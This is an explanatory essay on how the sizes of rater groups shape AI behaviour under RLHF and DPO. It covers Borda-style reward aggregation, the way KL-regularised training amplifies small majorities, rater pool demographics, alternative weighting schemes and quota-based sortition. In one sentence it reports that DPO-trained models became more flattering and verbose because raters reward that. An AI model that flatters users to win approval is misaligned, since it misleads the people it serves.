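# Weighting over-represented and under-represented groups when human preferences are used to shape AI behaviour

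## How human judgments shape a model, and where group sizes enter

A conversational AI system such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The developer then uses human judgments to adjust the model's behaviour. People compare pairs of answers, score them, or vote on written principles, and training moves the model towards what they favoured. People who give these judgments are called raters (papers also use annotators, labellers or evaluators), and the raters who took part in a project make up its pool.

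The pool seldom resembles the target population, the people whose views the developer wants the model to reflect. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes the mismatch as a few thousand raters for billions of users. A group is over-represented when its share of the pool, or of the judgments, is larger than it ought to be, and under-represented when that share is smaller. Developers can correct the imbalance by recruiting differently, by giving some judgments more weight and others less, or by changing what the training optimises. Pollsters have long dealt with skewed samples, but the problem is more serious in AI because one model answers everybody and training can turn a small error in the average into a large error in behaviour.

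A minority view is a preference that less than half of the target population holds, whether or not those people share a demographic group or anything else.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to build InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons, and used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the main model answered further prompts while a learning algorithm adjusted it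 to raise its scores from the reward model. The resulting model is called the policy, meaning the trained AI seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about choice. If answers X and Y have scores r(X) and r(Y), the chance that a rater prefers X is

P(X over Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

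Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = − Σ log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

with one term in the sum for every comparison. The formula has no place for the rater's identity. Someone who supplies 200 comparisons contributes 200 terms, and a group that supplies 80% of the comparisons contributes 80% of the terms.

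### An example with two groups

Suppose 800 raters from group A and 200 from group B each judge once which of two answers to a prompt, X or Y, they prefer. X is preferred by 65% of group A (520 people) and 20% of group B (40 people), so it wins with 560 of 1,000 votes. But suppose the target population is 60% A and 40% B.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Support for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 80% | 20% | 0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 20% = 56% |
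| Target population | 60% | 40% | 0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 20% = 47% |

X loses when the groups are weighted by their population shares, and wins only if group A supplies more than two-thirds of the judgments. Every rater answered honestly, but the raw count makes X the model's behaviour even though only 47% of the target population prefers it. Correcting the shares doesn't protect that 47%, who become the losing side in place of the 53% who prefer Y.

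Group size can affect this result through who is in the pool, how many judgments each person gives, and how the training rule settles disagreement. The training rule needs explaining first, because it determines how much damage can result when a group's share is wrong.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

With two answers, the reward model reproduces the head count, but real prompts have many candidate answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training. They report that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

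The derivation is short. Assume unlimited comparisons for a single prompt, and let every answer have its own free score. Write P(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. The average loss is

−E[P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

with y and z drawn at random from the candidate answers. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(y) leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. That condition works out as

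average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that illustrates what this favours. Twenty-three voters rank three options, relabelled P, Q and R here to avoid confusion with the two groups.

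| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

With two points for a first place and one for a second, R gets 25, Q gets 24 and P gets 20. R wins because only four voters put it last, even though only six put it first, the fewest of the three. Other reasonable rules produce different winners. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, elects P, and ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, elects Q.

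Borda favours answers that most people find acceptable and penalises divisive ones. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. Borda gives a minority some protection, because answers the minority dislikes lose points, but answers that it loves and others dislike lose points too. In both cases the minority's influence is proportional to its share of the judgments, because the pool's Borda score is an average over raters.

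In practice, reward models depart from the ideal in ways that can make group size matter again. A real reward model shares its parameters across all prompts and answers, so it cannot set each score freely. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and co-authors showing that a simple linear reward model, once fitted, can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This happens when other comparisons dominate the fit because they are more numerous or have more influence on the parameters. A small group whose judgments concern unusual topics is probably more exposed to this than a large one, though the theorem is not about groups. Adding near-copies of one answer to the candidates can also change the scores of the others, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

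### How a narrow lead becomes near-certainty

A 56% majority for X produces a reward of only log(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 in its favour. This would be harmless if the policy gave X 56% of the time, but it usually does not.

The final training step maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A small β means harder optimisation, so any gap between scores has a larger effect on the probabilities.

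Suppose the starting model produces X and Y equally often. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces X, first when the developer weights all judgments in the pool equally, and then when the judgments are weighted to match each group's share of the population.

| β | Trained on the raw pool (56%) | Trained on population shares (47%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 23% |
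| 0.05 | 99% | 8% |

An error of nine percentage points in the average has become a difference of about 91 points in what users see. With the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, the same formula would produce Y in only about six answers per million if the raw count were used. Actual training stops short of the optimum, and a real model chooses among far more than two answers, so these figures show the direction and strength of the effect but do not predict how any particular product will behave.

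Gârbacea makes a similar point with a 60/40 split between raters who like direct answers and raters who want caveats. Training favours the 60%, and a user in the minority on several such questions gets a model that suits them badly on all of them.

### Direct Preference Optimization and constitutions

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the exact form of the optimal policy in reverse. If the policy is the starting probability times e^(r/β), then the reward of an answer must equal β × log(policy probability / starting probability), up to a constant that cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that adjusts the policy directly. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, write it for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ to a prompt x as

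− log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] ),

averaged over all the comparisons in the pool, where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. The engineering is simpler, but the counting is the same. Each comparison still has one term, whoever gave it, and with enough data and a flexible enough model the optimum is the one in the table above.

In this field, a constitution is a written list of principles used to train or guide a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, people write the principles and a model does most of the judging. Conitzer and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, the model drafts an answer and repeatedly revises it to fit principles drawn from the list, and the final versions become training examples. In the second, a feedback model reads some of the principles and two answers, and the probability it assigns to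 each answer becomes training data for a reward model. The reward model and the policy work much as before.

A few written principles can replace many thousands of human comparisons. Group sizes then matter among the people who write or approve those principles. Anthropic acknowledged that it chose the principles in its first constitution in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. A later project, Collective Constitutional AI, asked members of the public for principles instead. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself a product of aggregation, at the level of principles rather than individual comparisons, and that somebody must still decide what happens when two principles conflict.

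### Who is in the pool

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) has an appendix with results from an optional, anonymous survey of raters, who were more likely to be White and American. It also argues that the people who label a model's training data should include members of the groups the model will affect.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Selection had already narrowed the pool by opinion as well as background. Candidates labelled sensitive material and ranked answers, and Ouyang and colleagues favoured those who agreed with the researchers' labels, with a soft cut-off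 at 75% agreement. The team could not legally hire on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

Whether it is a fault to screen raters for agreement with the researchers depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developers' judgment, raters who provide evidence, and raters who exercise authority of their own. Such screening makes good sense for the first role but is hard to defend for the last. The InstructGPT paper states that the team aligned the model to a specific reference group, without claiming that this group was the right one.

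Some evidence suggests, however, that a small pool of raters can capture much of what other raters prefer. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as those who had. The team also split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 69.6% accuracy for the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But the new raters came from the same vendors, and most of the prompts were everyday writing tasks, so these results provide little evidence about contested questions.

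Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to draw on a much broader pool of people and record who was in it. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through the research platform Prolific. Participants described themselves in a survey, then talked with 21 language models, often about values or divisive subjects, and rated the answers. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the team used samples matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, it ran separate country studies so that no region's most active workers would dominate the sample.

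The dataset is still heavily skewed geographically. Almost half the participants live in the two countries with census samples. Only 4% were born in Asia and about 8% in Africa, and every eligible worker the team found in Africa lived in South Africa. All participants speak English. The table compares PRISM with earlier pools, using figures Kirk and colleagues assembled.

| Pool | People described | Main countries | White | University degree | Under 35 |
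|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 28 | US 100% | 68% | 71% | 46% |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 533 | UK 100% | 81% | 100% | 48% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | 32% | 89% | 74% |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | US 26%, UK 23% | 65% | 59% | 50% |

The same team tested how the composition of a pool affects people outside it. They drew small groups, let each group's average rating pick one of the 21 models, and then measured how the wider sample rated that model. Groups of ten made worse choices than groups of a hundred, and groups of only men tended to make choices that left everyone else worse off. But in the American sample, a hundred White raters appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a hundred representative ones, while non-White participants were worse off. The experiment chose among finished models and didn't train any, so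 it probably misses the amplification described above.

Commercial developers now disclose less than OpenAI did in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5. Companies mostly explain how raters compare answers. They say little about how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data, and recent documents often leave out the collection of human feedback. Without those details, an outsider cannot fill in even the first row of the two-group table for a current product.

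### How many judgments each person gives

A group's share of the raters can differ greatly from its share of the judgments. Suppose the developer in the example corrects its recruitment and hires 600 raters from group A and 400 from group B, matching the population. If each A rater completes twice as many comparisons as each B rater, A supplies 75% of the judgments, and X wins again with about 54%.

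Real pools are at least this uneven. The 28 people in the Anthropic row of the table gave more than 80% of all the feedback in that project. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, reports 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median rater completed 26 conversations, and some completed many more. If groups differ in pay, spare time or command of the platform's language, the share of these prolific raters will also differ between groups. PRISM avoided much of this imbalance by asking everyone for six conversations. Some participants completed more or fewer, so the team also released a balanced subset of 1,246 people.

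### How the training rule settles disagreement

Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater because of cost. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so disagreement was common, but with one rater per comparison it could appear only as a pattern of differing choices across similar prompts.

Other projects collect several judgments per comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this, and that it changes the reward model's voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the two-group example, 56% for X becomes the label "X is better", and the other 44% of judgments are discarded. The label is the same whether A supplies 67% of the judgments or 99%, but a small shift across the two-thirds line reverses it.

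Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested both the pool of raters and the rule for combining their ratings. They collected 27,375 ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White or female raters scored between 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black or male raters, respectively. Under a rule that kept every rating, toxicity fell by roughly 53% more than under majority voting. However, a model can become less toxic without coming any closer to what its raters wanted.

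Some of the disagreement may not be about preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing noise is sensible, but if inconsistent raters are more common in one group, perhaps because the instructions are in its second language, filtering them out will also reduce that group's share of the data.

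Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose group A mildly prefers X and group B strongly objects to it. If each person makes one choice, the data look the same as if A's preference were strong and B's objection mild. Ouyang and colleagues saw a related difficulty, and suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately.

Pooled training can still be useful, even for people with unusual tastes. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had them talk to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a model trained by DPO on everybody's pooled ratings to the generic version, and a model fitted to each person's own past ratings did only marginally better than the pooled one. Pooled training can adapt to some differences because people with different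 concerns tend to ask different questions. Both trained models had also become more flattering and more verbose, which raters reward in a short session, so the participants' shared preferences may partly reflect a liking for flattery.

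## Deciding whose views should count, and for how much

A developer who leaves the judgments unweighted is still weighting each group by its share of the raters recruited. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that every objective for training on preferences amounts to a rule for collective decisions, even if nobody intended one. They list as an open problem who should choose the weights and how other people could contest the choice. More data won't settle what the weights should be, because somebody must first specify the population to sample. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves only that a large enough sample will very probably reflect the population it comes from. Qiu's framework also weights issues by importance, and developers set those weights, often without noticing, when they decide which prompts raters see.

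The first step is therefore to choose target shares, meaning how much of the total weight each group ought to have. In the running example, if group A has a share w of the weight, support for X is

0.65w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.45w,

and, as before, X wins only if w is above two-thirds. Each proposal below is a different way of choosing w.

### Equal weight per person or per group

The obvious starting point is to count everyone in the target population equally. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* builds on this idea and notes that political theorists widely regard it as the defining feature of democracy. Equal weighting is also easy to defend to the losing side, because nobody has to argue that one person's opinion should count for more than another's. In the example, w is 60% and X has 47% support.

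The first difficulty is choosing the population, which could be the model's current users, the adults of one country, or everyone the system affects. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone affected, and suggest that small children and animals might need dedicated representatives. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, observe that every election so far has used unequal weights, because people outside the electorate have a weight of zero. By the same reasoning, a company that matches its raters to the American census gives its users in India no weight. Equal weights also do little for a minority whose members always vote together and are always outvoted.

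A developer can instead give each group or country the same share. This makes most sense when the model has to work for each group separately, as when a company releases it in five countries of very different sizes. In the example, w falls to 50% and support for X to 42.5%, and each member of B counts one and a half times as much as each member of A. If A made up 99% of the population and B 1%, each member of B would count 99 times as much.

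The result of weighting groups equally also depends heavily on where the developer draws the boundaries between them. Suppose the developer divides B into two groups with identical opinions. A now has a third of the weight instead of half, and support for X drops to 35%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Giving a small group more weight can also weaken a minority view. X is the minority view in the target population, and 39 of every 47 people who hold it belong to A, the larger group. Moving from population weights to equal group weights weakens X further. With β at 0.1, the share of the optimal policy's responses that express X would fall from 23% to 5%.

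### Extra weight for small groups

The European Parliament allocates seats by a compromise between counting people and counting countries. Small countries have more seats per head than large ones, but fewer in total. The legal term is degressive proportionality. The European Council (2023) requires that, before rounding, each member from a more populous state represents more citizens than each member from a less populous one, and that a larger population entitles a state to more seats. No state has fewer than six seats or more than 96.

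Germany has one seat in the European Parliament for about every 867,000 people and Malta has one for about every 87,000, based on the population figures in Pukelsheim's *Composition of the European Parliament* (2024). The case for this gap is that a strictly proportional share of the 720 seats would leave Malta with less than one, and a single member cannot reflect disagreement among the Maltese. Small groups in a rater pool have the same problem, because five people out of a thousand reveal very little about how opinions differ within their group. But a developer who only wants better information can recruit more people from the group and then give each of their judgments less weight to compensate. The argument therefore supports including more people from small groups more clearly than it supports giving those groups more influence.

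The main objection is that the gap departs from equality between persons, and the two conditions don't determine by how much. In a 2024 resolution in the Official Journal of the European Union, Parliament concedes that the current method doesn't automatically comply even with degressive proportionality. The European Council asked for an objective and durable method by the end of 2026. *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024), a study for the Parliament, looks for a way to combine extra seats for small states with equality between voters across the Union. Pukelsheim's slides present a formula that gives each state four seats and shares out the rest in proportion to population raised to the power 0.81. The exponent is a convenient way to compare schemes, since 1 gives equal weight per person and 0 gives equal weight per group.

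Lionel Penrose's square-root rule, from 1946, makes each group's voting power proportional to the square root of its size. It applies when each group takes an internal vote and sends a delegate who casts the group's whole weight for the majority's choice. One member can change the delegate's vote only if the others are tied. If n members vote independently, as if tossing fair coins, the chance of a tie is about √(2/(πn)), which is 8% for a group of 100 and 0.8% for a group of 10,000. The second group is a hundred times larger, but each member's chance of changing the delegate's vote is only ten times smaller. The larger group's delegate should therefore have ten times as much voting power, so that members of both groups have the same influence on the final decision.

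This derivation assumes that voters are independent of one another. Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, derive the square-root rule differently, for choices along a scale, but describe the finding as fragile. When opinion divides along group lines, proportionality soon becomes the fair rule. A group that leans one way rarely splits evenly, so the coin-tossing formula overstates each member's influence. The running example is polarised along group lines. Ordinary reward-model training also has no delegates, because each comparison enters the loss separately. The square-root argument becomes relevant only if a developer first reduces each group to a single verdict.

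### Weight by how much a decision affects people

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, state the all-affected principle as the view that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects her interests. That determines who takes part but not how much each person counts. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that each person's power should be proportional to her stake, which is how much the decision affects her interests rather than how strongly she feels about it. On this view, votes should be equal when stakes are roughly equal, as they usually are in a general election.

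Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that it is disrespectful to let people with little at stake overrule people with a great deal at stake, and that people govern their own lives better when they have most power over what affects them most. They also prove a theorem. Let I(x) measure how well option x serves a person's interests, and let f be a concave function, so that a given gain counts for more when the person is badly off. In a vote between x and y, each person gets the weight

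|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x wins exactly when its supporters' total gain is larger than its opponents' total loss, that is, when the sum of f(I) over all people is higher for x. Because the option with the higher sum always wins, the weighted vote cannot produce a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P.

If weights are proportional to stakes, and each member of B has twice as much at stake in the choice between X and Y as each member of A, A's share of the weight falls to 43% and support for X falls to 39%. The InstructGPT team's idea of listening more to a minority when a text affects it disproportionately applies this principle to a single prompt. These weights have to change with the question, because someone may have a large stake in one pair of answers and almost none in another. For example, disabled raters might get extra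 weight on prompts about disability but not on prompts about pasta recipes.

Measuring stakes is the hard part. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that it requires a theory of justice, and that they have no ready-made method. Angell and Huseby agree that votes should follow how much a decision affects people, but they object to building a theory of justice into the weights. People disagree about justice, so a designer who builds in one theory has settled a question that people ought to settle together. Angell and Huseby also consider the worry that rich people, with interests in many places, would collect extra votes. They reply that sums of money don't measure the strength of an interest, but admit that some rich people would have more influence than some poor people.

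They reject a rival scheme by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that gives everyone the same fixed amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. They object that it equalises a resource without equalising people's control over their own lives. The scheme does have a practical advantage for AI training, because a developer could give each rater the same number of points to spread over topics without having to estimate anyone's stakes.

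Voluntary participation sometimes produces a similar result by accident. If enough of an indifferent 60% majority stays away, a 40% minority with a lot at stake will win. But people with a lot at stake may have no time to take part.

### Weight by expertise or use

John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because knowing more about whether a policy will work doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests, or a wish to advance them. They think experts should gain influence by persuading others. They make an exception for questions on which everyone has the same interests and people differ only in what they know. Whether a drug dose is correct is such a question, so a pharmacist's judgment should count for more than a passer-by's. The exception doesn't cover how blunt the answer should be. Raters often have to judge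 both in a single comparison, so a developer who wants to use experts should probably separate the two.

Developers could also weight people by how much they use the model, in which case X would win if group A accounted for 75% of use. Usage logs make this easy, and heavy users are exposed to the model's behaviour more than others. But many people whom a model affects never use it, such as job applicants whose letters it screens. Weighting by use can also reinforce itself, because a model that suits group A attracts more use from A, which increases A's weight further.

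The table compares these choices. The last column is the frequency of X under the optimal policy, with β at 0.1 and the same starting model as before.

| Basis for the weights | Share of A | Support for X | Frequency of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 60% | 47% | 23% |
| Square root of group size | 55% | 45% | 11% |
| Equal per group | 50% | 42.5% | 5% |
| Stakes, if B's are double | 43% | 39% | 1% |
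| Use, if A accounts for 75% | 75% | 54% | 82% |

### WeBuildAI: letting participants set the weights

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) put explicit weights into a working system. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations that feed people. Its staff chose each recipient by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly without sending volunteer drivers too far.

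The team built a small model of each participant's views. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as poverty rate and travel time, and some also wrote their own scoring rules. For every new donation, each person's model ranked all eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. The final system contained 23 models, for three employees, eight representatives of recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple) and six donors.

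The researchers then asked participants how much each group should count. All but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles. On average, the *WeBuildAI* participants gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Thirteen of 15 put staff first, because staff manage the operation and know the whole system. Fourteen, including the donors, put donors last or joint last, because donors have no further part once the food leaves their doors. Each group divided its votes equally among its members, so an employee had about 15 of every 100 votes, a recipient's representative had three and a donor had fewer than two.

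The team ran the system on records of 1,760 past donations. It spread donations more evenly than the staff had, with a Gini index of 42 instead of 68 (0 means every organisation receives the same number of donations, and 100 means one receives them all). The median trip was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15, and the food went to somewhat poorer areas. These are good results, but the comparison was with overworked human dispatchers, so it doesn't show that the 46/24/19/11 weights work better than equal weights would have.

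Participants had mostly given more weight to groups with knowledge and involvement than to those with the most at stake. The people who would eat the food perhaps had the strongest claim under the all-affected principle, but they had no vote, partly because the charity didn't have their contact details. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The staff's models emphasised travel time more than the others did, and one volunteer was troubled that they gave little weight to poverty and access to food. Asking participants to set the weights still required somebody to decide whose opinions about the weights to average. In this case, those opinions came from a small group of volunteers and staff, nearly all of them white.

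Roles are also much clearer in a food charity than among chatbot users. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) observe in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* that participatory approaches to AI remain largely context-specific.

### Proportional representation

Even when groups' preferences are weighted before averaging, one side still gets everything if the training rule picks a single winner. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, defines proportional representation as a requirement on the results. A group of people with similar preferences must get its way at least in proportion to its size. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) describes a version for a series of decisions in which people approve some of the options each time. If 30% of voters can agree on at least one option in every round,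 the outcome must satisfy them in at least 30% of the rounds.

Peters gives the example of raters of whom 60% dislike emojis and 40% like them. If each prompt is decided by a separate majority vote, the model learns never to use emojis. A proportional rule would recommend them on about 40% of prompts. Phragmén's rule, developed in Sweden in the 1890s, can achieve this by tracking whose preferences have already been met. In one version, each decision carries a load of 1, split equally among the people who approve of it, and the rule picks the option that keeps the largest individual total as low as possible. Suppose six raters oppose emojis and four favour them. The first answer has no emojis, because this adds only 1/6 to each of the six, while using emojis would add 1/4 to each of the four. On the second prompt, leaving emojis out again would raise the six to 2/6 each, so the answer includes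 them and the four rise to 1/4 each. After five prompts, three answers have no emojis and two have them.

Majority rule would have made it five to nothing, and equality between the two groups would have aimed for an even split. Under proportional representation, the four also gain nothing by dividing into two groups of two, because only their numbers count. In the running example, if the same people took the same sides on a hundred similar prompts, X's supporters could expect to get their way on about 47. These supporters come from both A and B, and the rule can be applied without knowing which group each supporter belongs to.

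It is less clear what proportionality should mean when one answer is better than the others. If 40% of raters make the same arithmetic mistake, the model should not repeat it in 40% of its answers. Peters raises this difficulty because preference data mix judgments of quality with matters of taste. Even on matters of taste, if 40% of raters prefer emojis, a person who hates them will see them in 40% of answers unless the model has information about who is asking. The method also needs data that link each rater's choices across prompts, and proportionality might still be lost when a developer fits a reward model to the results.

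Some early evidence supports it. Peters and two co-authors used the Moral Machine data, in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They trained a model of each participant and used the models' predictions as votes on new cases. Proportional rules produced decisions that drew on several perspectives, while Borda-style voting and a single model trained on everyone's answers tended to follow the majority.

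### Choosing the groups

Any scheme that allocates influence by group must specify the groups. The European Parliament uses nationality, and WeBuildAI used roles. PRISM used age, gender and ethnicity for its census samples, but the availability of statistics is a weak reason to choose an attribute. Religion or disability may matter more for what people want from a model, and language may determine whether they can use it at all.

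Matching attributes one at a time can also miss their intersections. A pool of 100 people might have the right number of women and of people from an ethnic minority, yet contain no women from that minority. Giving every combination its own share soon becomes impractical. Five age bands, two genders, five ethnic categories, three levels of education and four regions make 600 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 raters would average fewer than two people in each. A developer has to choose a few intersections that matter for the model's use and leave the others unchecked.

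Opinion groups avoid some of this, because they consist of people who judge alike. They would put X's supporters in A and B together, whereas demographic weights treat them as parts of two opposing blocs. Raising B's share makes its own X supporters, one in five of its members, less likely to get the answer they want. If demographic traits predict preferences poorly, weights based on them will often miss the disagreement that matters. But a developer can't recruit people by opinion group before learning their opinions, no census gives the groups' true sizes, and their membership may change from one topic to the next. Demographic groups have stable boundaries and known sizes, and outsiders can check whether a developer included them. For contested topics, it seems sensible to recruit by demographic group and then look for opinion groups in the judgments.

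The developer should publish the list of groups before anyone counts the votes. Otherwise, someone who knows the result and wants X to win could split A into three regions with the same opinions, leave B whole, and give all four groups equal weight. A would then have 75% of the weight, and X would win with 54%.

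## Recruiting raters to quotas and drawing panels by lot

Once a developer has chosen the groups and their target shares, it needs to find raters in those proportions before anyone judges an answer. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) repeats an old objection that pure lotteries can leave out a whole group by chance. If a group makes up 5% of the population, about 36% of random panels of 20 people will have no member from it. Some people are also much more willing to take part than others, which skews even a large sample. Quotas address both problems by reserving a number or range of places for each group, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

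### Setting the quotas

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, wanted to train a model on a panel that resembled American adults. They had 1,394 PRISM participants to choose from and set quotas on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Most of the target shares came from the US Census Bureau, and those for religion came from a Pew Research Center survey.

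Each quota was a range, so with a tolerance of 10%, a group with a target share of p had to make up between 0.9p and 1.1p of the panel. The team set no quota for "Other" and "Prefer not to say", which it treated as slack categories. Slack makes a valid panel easier to find, because population statistics rarely include counts for such categories. But it removes the guaranteed minimum, so people who chose "Other" because no listed religion fitted them could end up with no seats.

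A proportional tolerance is very tight for small groups. On a panel of 145, a group with a 1% share should have 1.45 seats, and the permitted range of about 1.3 to 1.6 contains no whole number. The developer has to widen the range, merge the group with another or enlarge the panel. For large groups, the same tolerance can change the result. In the running example, it would let group A have 64% of the seats instead of 60%, which raises support for X from 47% to 48.8%. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would produce X 38% of the time instead of 23%.

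Sana and colleagues used marginal quotas, which each limit a single attribute and leave combinations of attributes to chance. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, examined a 110-seat panel with marginal quotas and found that some combinations of two traits were more than 15 percentage points above or below their population share. Joint quotas reserve places for such combinations, but there are far too many to cover them all. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* describes a compromise, such as joint quotas for gender and race and separate quotas for income.

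Developers should also check the attributes that a recruitment platform has on file. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) used Prolific to balance raters by age and ethnicity, then asked them about their background again. Many answers didn't match the platform's records, and people recruited as Latino or Hispanic often described themselves as White.

### When no panel satisfies every quota

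Quotas that are reasonable separately can be impossible to meet together. Suppose every volunteer from group B has a degree. A 500-person panel with 200 seats for group B can then include at most 300 people without degrees, so it cannot meet a quota of 325, however many volunteers from group A lack a degree.

With many attributes, such conflicts are hard to spot. Flanigan and colleagues prove that deciding whether any valid panel exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But for real panels, standard optimisation software can usually find a valid panel or show that there isn't one. If there isn't, the team's program suggests the smallest relaxation of the quotas that would make one possible.

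Somebody still has to decide which quota to relax. The organisers of one assembly had set exact targets that no panel could meet, but they had also ranked the targets by importance, so the researchers relaxed the lowest-ranked one. It makes sense to agree on such a ranking before recruitment starts. Otherwise the quota for the hardest group to recruit is likely to be relaxed, and that group may be the reason for having quotas.

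Quotas also limit the size of the panel. The largest panel that met all of Sana and colleagues' quotas had 145 members, about a tenth of the people available. The team drew on participants from every country to make the quotas feasible, so only 56 members came from PRISM's American sample and 27 from the British one. The panel roughly matched American adults in religion, age and education, although most of its members were recruited elsewhere.

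### Drawing the panel by lot

Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery, usually subject to quotas. Its best-known modern use is the citizens' assembly, in which a panel of ordinary people discusses a public policy question. Organisers typically invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom 2% to 5% respond. The volunteers usually include too many people from some groups, such as university graduates, so an algorithm draws a panel from them that meets the quotas.

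The lottery gives volunteers a chance of a seat without letting the organisers pick favourites. These chances can't be equal, because a volunteer from a scarce group needs a better chance than one from a plentiful group. The aim is to make the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

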